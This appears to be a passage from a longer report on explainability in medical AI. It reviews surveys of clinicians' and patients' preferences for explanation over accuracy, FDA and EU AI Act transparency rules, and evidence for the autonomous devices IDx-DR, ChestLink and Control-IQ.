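Most people will accept an explanation if they give up nothing to get it. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% agreed it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, with 64% agreeing strongly. The physicians preferred a box on the image combined with a written report to the other explanations they saw. But across all the kinds of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, so wanting an explanation evidently did not protect them from wrong advice.

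Other researchers compare explanations only with each other. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh considered three cases from a tool that estimates risk in pregnancy. In 30 of 42 choices, they preferred an explanation that combined two methods. This result may help the developers choose a display, but the participants could not trade the explanation for a more accurate tool. All 14 also had less than five years' clinical experience.

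### Two juries that had to choose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, broadly similar in background to the English population. Over five days, the jurors questioned expert witnesses and debated whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

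The jurors voted on three hypothetical systems in each of four situations. System A could explain its reasoning from start to end but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Decision | Jurors who called an explanation fairly or very important | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
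|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 10 of 36 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 13 of 36 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 24 of 36 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 26 of 36 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the kidney case, 13 jurors called an explanation important but only three jurors chose a system that offered one, so at least ten of the 13 must have voted for C, which offered none. People with the same opinions can therefore strongly approve of explanations in one survey and strongly support an unexplained system in another.

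The jurors argued that an accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives and that patients don't normally hear how doctors reached it. They thought kidney patients mainly needed to know that they had a match. One juror compared this to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. But a patient who was passed over would have more reason to ask why. Rueda and colleagues argued that hospitals owe such patients an explanation, whereas the jurors mostly considered the more accurate system fairer. A few jurors worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier, or that patients would have no recourse after a mistake.

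The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker, while in the other cases they were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts. The jurors also had to assume that explanations reduce accuracy, which was not true of the retinal and knee models built around a readable step. The main questions were about explaining decisions to the people affected. A juror who thinks a stroke patient needs no explanation might still want the doctor to have a brain scan to check.

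Physicians may want explanations more than patients do because they have to answer for the decision. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest this as one reason why 88% of the 170 physicians surveyed by Diprose and colleagues preferred explainable AI. However, Diprose's team did not ask the physicians to give up any accuracy, so their result is not directly comparable with that of van der Veer's team.

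### A forced choice that favoured explanations

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question offered a choice between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decision path is clearly comprehensible and an AI with "a higher accuracy" whose decision path is not. Of the 12,563 who answered, 70.2% chose the comprehensible one. The share ranged from 62.8% in Asia to 80.8% in South America, although the patients were a convenience sample and may not represent their regions.

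These patients faced an easier choice than the jurors because they could have a clear explanation from an AI that was already highly accurate. The jurors could get a full explanation only from a system that was worse than an expert. The patients also weren't told how much accuracy they would lose, so "higher accuracy" could have meant 96% instead of 95%, or 99% instead of 90%. In addition, the jurors had heard days of evidence, while many of the patients were filling in a form in a waiting room. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these differences mattered most.

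Patients also disagree about which errors an accurate AI should avoid. When Busch and colleagues asked patients what kind of AI they would prefer, 46.5% chose one that almost never misses a diagnosis but often gives false alarms, 36.3% chose one that almost never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses a diagnosis, and the rest wanted a balance.

### How a survey can make accuracy look unimportant

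In a conjoint survey, people choose between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to their choices. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint survey of 1,027 Danish adults. In each of 12 tasks, respondents chose one of three hospital AI systems, which differed in six features, or rejected them all. The table lists the four features that mattered most, with higher scores for more attractive options.

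| Feature | Least attractive option | Most attractive option | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | The system (−1.900) | The physician (1.900) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None (−0.836) | As good as a physician's (1.106) | 27.3% |
| Testing for biased decisions | Not tested (−0.602) | Tested (0.602) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Equal to a physician's (−0.319) | Significantly better (0.267) | 6.6% |

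The usual way to calculate importance is:

importance = (highest score − lowest score for the feature) ÷ (sum of these differences for all features)

For explanation, the difference is 1.94, and the six differences add up to about 7.90. This gives about 25%, close to the published 27.3%.

A feature's importance therefore depends on which options the researchers include. Ploug and colleagues left out an AI that performed worse than physicians because they assumed no hospital would introduce one. If they had included that option and it had scored −2 (an invented figure), the difference for performance would have risen from 0.59 to 2.27, and performance would have made up about 24% of the total, compared with 20% for explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a worse-performing option would probably have changed the result.

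The survey still shows that many people would give up some additional accuracy for an explanation. With everything else equal, a system that matches a physician in both performance and explanation scores 0.79 (1.106 − 0.319), while one that performs significantly better but offers no explanation scores −0.57. However, like the survey by Busch and colleagues, this one described the size of the improvement only in words.

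*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, by Haggenmüller and colleagues, reports another conjoint survey on AI, in which dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% and 16.0%, so familiarity with AI may not make people care less about explanations.

In the same survey, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions. Patients may not need to know how lithium works to consent to taking it, but given this result, a doctor who uses an untraceable AI without telling them is leaving out something that could change their decision.

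### Clinicians who want to know less

Clinicians often care more about what they can do with an output than about how the software produced it. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because staff were already overwhelmed with information. A few disagreed, saying that explanations would increase their trust or reveal an algorithm's weaknesses.

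Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability strictly, as the ability to comprehend every step from input to output. Clinicians could reject the need for that and still want something to check. The researchers showed them ECGs with colours that marked whether the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, was normal or prolonged. In the terms of the knee example, most of them wanted a readable output more than a readable reason. They liked seeing which part of the recording the software had considered, and cared less that the colours came from an algorithm people could follow.

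The condition of guaranteed accuracy also matters, because the clinicians did not think current ECG software met it. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned in training to ignore it. A junior doctor described being terrified when a machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not find on the recording. That doctor could still check the warning against the ECG, but some interviewees worried about losing access to the original data once software had processed it. A radiologist who received only "tear, 83%" would have lost that access.

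Clinicians in the Netherlands also put practical guidance first. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their existing work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. A developer who asks colleagues what to display may therefore produce an accurate technical summary that leaves a doctor unsure what to do next. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support when an AI was uncertain or wrong, which a better display would not solve.

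A questionnaire can underestimate the demand for explanations if it asks only about trust. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. Yet participants consistently asked for explanations as a practical tool.

Some doctors would look at an explanation only when they disagreed with the AI. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* quotes a clinician in HIV care who would click for an explanation if the system rated a patient as high-risk and the clinician did not, but probably not if the two agreed. This would save time and still cover many of the system's errors. In the earlier hypothetical example, the system was wrong in 8% of cases and the doctor in 15%, with independent errors. Of the system's eight errors in every 100 cases,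 the doctor would disagree with 6.8 on average and open the explanation. She would make the same error in the other 1.2 and have no reason to question the system. The number of shared errors would grow if seeing the AI's answer first influenced her own.

### Keeping a doctor in charge

Patients often care more about a doctor making the final decision than about the AI being readable. In the Danish survey, responsibility had by far the greatest weight. An unexplained system that only matches a physician's performance scores 0.75 if the physician is responsible for the decision, while a fully explained and significantly better system scores −0.53 if the system itself is responsible. Busch and colleagues found a similar preference when they asked patients to assume that AI and physicians were equally accurate. Of those who answered, 72.9% wanted the two to diagnose together with the physician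 deciding, and only 4.4% wanted the AI to diagnose alone.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that a Gallup poll found over half of US adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. These people may be indirectly asking for readable outputs. A radiologist has the authority to override an output such as "tear, 83%", but without an image she has little basis for doing so. Patients who accept AI because a doctor supervises it might change their minds if they knew how little the doctor could see, though the polls do not test this.

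The AI's role also affects patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, potential patients read about consultations in which a physician used AI while making a decision. They trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had supplied only extra analyses or visualisations. Some feared that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician. This finding favours software that prepares readable material for a doctor, such as a tissue map, over software that returns an answer.

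Survey results can depend on whether the question is about trust or preference. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, participants trusted a doctor working alone the most and a doctor using AI the least, but they preferred decisions a doctor made with a conventional risk score. A hospital could therefore cite the same survey for or against giving doctors decision tools. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because participants may have reacted to the label "AI" rather than to how well a doctor could follow the calculation.

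### Different explanations for doctors and patients

People who want an explanation may want different kinds. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of diagnoses. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins for patients were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations. *Imaginative Thought* gives an example of a counterfactual explanation in which a bank customer learns that she would have received a loan if she had asked for $2,000 less.

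Patients might like such explanations because they seem to offer something to act on. The customer can safely follow the bank's explanation because the bank's software determines who gets the loan, but a medical model only predicts what will happen to the patient, often from confounded records. If sicker patients received larger doses of a drug, a faithful counterfactual might be "your predicted risk would be lower if your dose were smaller". That would be true of the model, but a patient who took it as advice might cut back on a drug she needs.

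## Devices in use and the rules they must meet

Neither US nor EU law makes human-readable output a general condition for selling medical AI. US law exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. From August 2028, EU law will require that users be able to interpret the output of most medical AI, but it does not specify how much explanation that takes. Regulators in the US and Europe have already authorised systems whose decisions no clinician checks first.

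### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that includes much medical software. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision-support software from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's current guidance on which software the Act excludes. It isn't legally binding, but developers use it to predict whether FDA will treat their software as a device.

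Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria in the statute:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
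4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion, the review test, is the closest US law comes to requiring readability. FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet it by stating what the software is for, listing its inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant information and point out missing or unexpected data.

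These recommendations do not rule out opaque models. FDA lists machine learning among the approaches a developer might summarise, and it applies the same standard however complex or secret the software is. But the clinician should be able to understand the inputs. A treatment recommendation based on blood pressure and lactate would be more likely to meet that standard than one based on membership of an unnamed cluster.

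In one of FDA's examples, software uses the age and average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to list follow-up options, such as a breathing test. It meets FDA's criteria because it identifies its inputs, explains its analysis and compares the patient with similar people in its database. It also warns the doctor if several days of step data are missing.

In the other example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It doesn't qualify for the exemption because the doctor can't tell which information it considered, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the advice. A large data set and a summary of performance are therefore not enough.

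The guidance includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A developer could display "key variables" from a post hoc method that misrepresents the model, and a doctor would have no way of knowing. The statutory criterion also depends on what the software is intended to enable, rather than on whether clinicians catch its errors, and FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. In experiments, clinicians often followed wrong advice even when it came with an explanation, so software could meet the review criterion without providing much protection.

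### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA's new guidance is more permissive than the previous version, from 2022, about single recommendations and risk scores, but its treatment of images and urgent decisions is largely unchanged.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate | Device | Still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if it meets the other criteria |
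| Predicts a long-term risk, such as a future heart attack | Device | May benefit from the same leniency |
| Supports a time-critical decision | Device | Device |
| Analyses a medical image | Device | Device |

In 2022, FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept an answer when it is the only one they see. This gave developers a reason to add alternatives even when only one option made medical sense. The law firm Covington considers the change meaningful, but notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

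In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list, which casts some doubt on the old reasoning. Advice in a list may look more open to review without making doctors more critical of it.

FDA also relaxed its wording about algorithms. In 2022 it asked developers to summarise the logic or methods behind a recommendation. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, which could include the logic and methods. It also says developers should put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. This would probably suit the UK clinicians who wanted to "know less", but a shorter summary also gives a sceptical doctor less to examine.

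Time-critical software used to fail two of the criteria because FDA thought that it directed doctors instead of supporting them and that doctors had no time to review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the agency dropped the first objection but kept the second. Such software still counts as a device, because failing one criterion is enough. FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete leftover references to the old position. Covington describes the time limit as an addition to the review test, but the 2022 guidance already included it in that test.

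FDA's reason is automation bias, or overreliance on automated advice, which is stronger in an emergency because doctors have less time to consider other information. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, or predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, is therefore a device. FDA may not enforce its device rules for software that predicts a more distant event from ordinary clinical data. It has not said exactly what counts as "time-critical", but hourly advice on vasopressin for a patient in septic shock almost certainly would.

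Raghupathi proposed postponing the full explanation in an emergency. The FDA's position is compatible with that, but it also means that if the doctor has no time to check the basis of the advice, someone has to examine the software before it reaches the ward.

### Image analysis, and what happens to software that fails

Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, however readable it is. De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system would be a device in the United States even though it produces a tissue map. A concept bottleneck model that let a radiologist correct every finding would also be a device. A program that works only from a radiologist's written findings could qualify for the exemption, because the radiologist has already interpreted the image.

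A controller that diagnosed a torn meniscus directly from k-space, without producing an image, would still be a device, because FDA counts imaging systems among the sources of signals covered by the first criterion.

Many treatment controllers fail the same criterion. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also treats hourly measurements of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern when software uses them to detect that a patient is deteriorating. A controller that tracks a patient's measurements through a hospital stay would therefore probably fail the criterion, even if its policy were a short table that any doctor could read.

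Software that fails any of the four criteria is regulated as a device, not banned. The company usually has to send FDA evidence before selling it. For most AI devices, the company must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval. FDA can authorise a device through any of these routes even if no clinician can follow how it reaches its output.

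US law thus treats readability partly as an alternative to official review. Software may reach a doctor without FDA having checked its accuracy if she can examine the basis of its advice. Otherwise, the developer has to give the agency evidence. London would approve of requiring evidence for opaque systems but would be less comfortable with the exemption, because readable advice can also be wrong.

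### FDA's guidance for regulated devices

FDA encourages transparency for software that is a device, but does not prescribe a particular display. In June 2024, it published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the regulators of Canada and the United Kingdom. Its principles, which are not binding, define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The phrase "when available" allows for the possibility that a developer may be unable to explain the logic. In January 2025, FDA also addressed transparency in a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The draft includes a sample model card, which is a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs.

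The FDA addressed closed-loop devices in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The agency asks manufacturers to analyse hazards such as a faulty sensor, to test how the controller handles differences between patients, and to define a fallback mode for when automatic control is no longer safe. It also worries that operators may lose track of what the machine is doing or lose the skill to take over.

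The most useful readable output for a supervisor is the state of the system: the latest measurement, the current dose and whether the automation is still in control. An anaesthetist watching a propofol controller needs to notice within seconds that a sensor has come loose. An explanation of how the policy network weighted its inputs would not help with that, although an engineer might want it later.

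### Europe's duty to make outputs interpretable

In the European Union, a medical AI product must comply with the device regulations and, in future, with the AI Act. The Act imposes its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. A medical system is high-risk if the software is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of medical AI.

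The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group says in its questions and answers (MDCG, 2025) that devices in the medium and higher risk classes can be high-risk under the AI Act, while most devices in the lowest class cannot. The Group also excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the device regulations. A hospital that built the knee controller for its own patients might therefore avoid duties that a company selling the same software would face.

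Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for its deployer (the organisation using it, such as a hospital) "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and any known risks to health. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

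An output of "Tear, 83%" might satisfy this if the instructions explained what the 83% means and how accurate the system is on each type of scanner. A stricter regulator could object that a radiologist can't properly interpret a diagnosis without a picture of the knee. The article doesn't settle the matter, and the technical standards that could make it more precise are late.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures should match the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

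The Act therefore allows closed loops, since it doesn't require approval of every action. It does require a way to halt the system in a safe state. Switching off a propofol controller during an operation could let the patient wake up, so a safe stop might mean continuing the infusion at a fixed rate and calling the anaesthetist.

A radiologist with no image to check may get little help from the power to overrule a diagnosis or from an awareness of automation bias. The article requires providers to make oversight possible but sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. Neither article explicitly requires a readable intermediate or a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

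### A right to explanation that misses most medical devices

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but it rarely applies to medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That annex covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are usually high-risk through Annex I instead, a list of product laws that includes the device regulations, so a patient whose knee scan was misread could not normally use Article 86.

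A few devices may fall under both annexes. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that under draft Commission guidelines, systems that triage emergency patients can also be medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* gives the example of a mental health application that reads facial expressions. The firm sees nothing in the Act that limits such a device to one set of rules, although it acknowledges some disagreement.

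Even where the right applies, the deployer only has to explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision, not the model's computation. A hospital could tell a patient that software ranked her as less urgent, that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and that her stable blood pressure supported the ranking. As with the transplant committee, this explanation would mean little if the nurse had simply accepted the ranking.

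### Later dates and overlapping rules

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from August 2, 2028, to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, including medical devices, and from December 2, 2027, to uses listed in Annex III. A triage device that falls under both annexes might have to meet the earlier date.

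Article 86 appears to apply from the general starting date of August 2, 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the provisions that the Omnibus postponed. However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much use a patient could make of the right before December 2027.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. An opaque device could therefore remain on sale after 2028 with no obligation under Articles 13 and 14. But a developer who made major changes to improve the device's performance at new hospitals might lose this exemption, which unfortunately discourages updates to models that need them regularly.

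The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A part that only optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. If a scanner manufacturer adds a controller that chooses k-space lines but leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist, the manufacturer could argue that the controller only makes the scanner faster. A regulator could reply that a badly chosen set of lines may hide a tumour. Software that also returned the diagnosis would be harder to exclude, because it would probably be a medical device in its own right.

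MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) explains that the industry body wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the device regulations alone. The EU made a change of this kind for machinery, but medical devices remain subject to both sets of rules.

The overlap between the AI Act and device law may still shrink. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit duties under the Act because product laws already provide equal protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed revising the device regulations in a way that would change how the Act applies to devices. According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would become the main framework and the Act would apply only to a limited extent. If legislators adopt this, device law will mainly determine what a medical AI must show its users.

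### Retinal screening without an eye doctor

The best-known autonomous diagnostic device is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. Unless the photographs are too poor to judge, the software reports that the patient should see an eye specialist or return for another test in 12 months. No eye doctor reviews the result before the patient receives it.

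FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo process in April 2018, based on a trial reported by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more extensive photographs and OCT scans, without seeing the software's results.

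Of the 819 participants with analysable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly ruled this out in 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for recruitment that favoured people likely to have the disease, Abràmoff and colleagues estimated its sensitivity at 87.2% and its specificity at 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

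This trial comes much closer to the evidence London asks for than anything available for the MRI controllers. The developers stopped changing the system before the trial, and ordinary clinic staff took the photographs from patients who would use such a test. However, the trial measured agreement with specialists, not whether screening saved anyone's sight. The evidence also applies only to the tested use, which did not include detecting other eye diseases.

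Some of IDx-DR's internal structure is readable. Abràmoff and colleagues describe separate detectors for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages, and a further step that combines their outputs. However, the clinic receives the referral decision, which a family doctor may not be able to judge even with the photographs. An eye specialist can, because the photographs remain on file. If a patient loses vision after a negative result, someone can check them to see whether the software missed the disease. The knee controller uses no images, so it would leave no such record.

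### Normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. If it detects any possible abnormality, it leaves the X-ray for a radiologist. It received European certification in 2022 as a class IIb device, the second-highest of the EU's risk classes.

The evidence behind that decision is harder to examine than the evidence for IDx-DR, because the private bodies that certify devices in Europe do not normally publish their assessments. Oxipit announced that the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at pilot sites. Such a count shows experience with the product, but it is weak evidence of accuracy unless independent readers have checked the results.

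Plesner, Müller and colleagues later provided such a check in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). They ran ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with those of specialist chest radiologists, who judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink correctly identified 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while the radiologists who wrote the original reports had identified 72.3%.

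The software achieved this by being very cautious. It classified only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, so it could have correctly taken over 7.8% of the radiologists' total workload. It would also have reported ten abnormal X-rays as normal, including one with a critical finding, so about one in 13 of its 130 normal reports would have been wrong. The radiologists' original reports missed far more abnormalities, but they covered all the X-rays, and some of the findings they left out may have been minor or already known.

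A radiologist can read ChestLink's report and check its conclusion against the accompanying X-ray. The report doesn't explain why the software was confident. It is hard to see what part of a normal X-ray an explanation could cite, because the finding is that nothing is wrong anywhere. A hospital would learn more by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software had cleared.

### Insulin pumps with rules a patient can learn

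Automatic insulin pumps act more independently than either imaging system, because they change the dose every few minutes while the patient works or sleeps. The FDA authorised one of the most widely used controllers, Tandem's Control-IQ, in December 2019. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) had tested it in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*.

The trial assigned 112 people to the controller and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. Over six months, the controller group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. A pump failure caused ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in one person using the controller.

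Control-IQ is also the most readable of the three devices. It predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the background flow of insulin according to published thresholds. In its standard mode, it increases the flow if predicted glucose is above 160 mg/dL (8.9 mmol/L), reduces it if predicted glucose is below 112.5 (6.2) and stops it if predicted glucose is below 70 (3.9). The display shows the latest glucose reading and whether the pump is raising, lowering or stopping insulin. A patient can use the display and the thresholds to work out why the pump stopped insulin overnight.

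| Device | Final output to check | Intermediate to inspect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Referral decision, with photographs on file | Signs of disease detected internally, not part of the basic result | No |
| ChestLink | Written report of a normal X-ray, with the X-ray on file | No | No |
| Control-IQ | Glucose reading and insulin delivery | A glucose prediction, used internally | Yes, the published dosing rules |

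Engineers wrote Control-IQ's rules rather than deriving them by reinforcement learning. No authorised device is publicly known to use a policy learned by reinforcement learning to choose treatments or to decide which measurements a scanner takes. One could exist unnoticed, because manufacturers often disclose little in their public summaries about how they trained their software. A company might also use reinforcement learning for a small internal step, such as finding a landmark on a scan.

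### What authorised imaging software shows

Most authorised imaging software assists a radiologist who also sees the scan. In *The clinician-AI interface* (2024), McNamara, Yi and Lotter found that the outputs of FDA-cleared software for interpreting medical images vary with the software's intended role. Some products mark a suspicious area, some estimate how likely a lesion is to be cancer, and others only move an urgent scan up the reading list.

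In the US, FDA's regulation for that last kind of software, known as triage and notification software, covers products that alert a clinician to an urgent scan but do not mark or highlight any location on the original image. The scan must also stay in the ordinary reading queue. Even if the software can locate a suspected brain haemorrhage, a company that wants to mark it for diagnosis must seek authorisation for a different type of device. FDA then usually expects evidence of how well clinicians read scans with the software's help.

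The rule has a good reason behind it, because a mark can influence what a radiologist sees. But it also means that a more readable product can require stronger evidence than one that returns only an alert, so a company in a hurry may choose to show less information.

Published documentation is also often incomplete. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on how fully they described the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and more than half of the summaries reported no performance figure. In Europe, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined the public documents for 14 certified radiology products in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*. The products received between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%.

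The FDA and European certifiers may have seen much more than the companies published, but the hospitals deciding whether to buy a product and the radiologists who will use it usually haven't. If a radiologist receives an alert without a location or a reason, the main reason to trust it is the product's track record, and for many products she cannot look that up.
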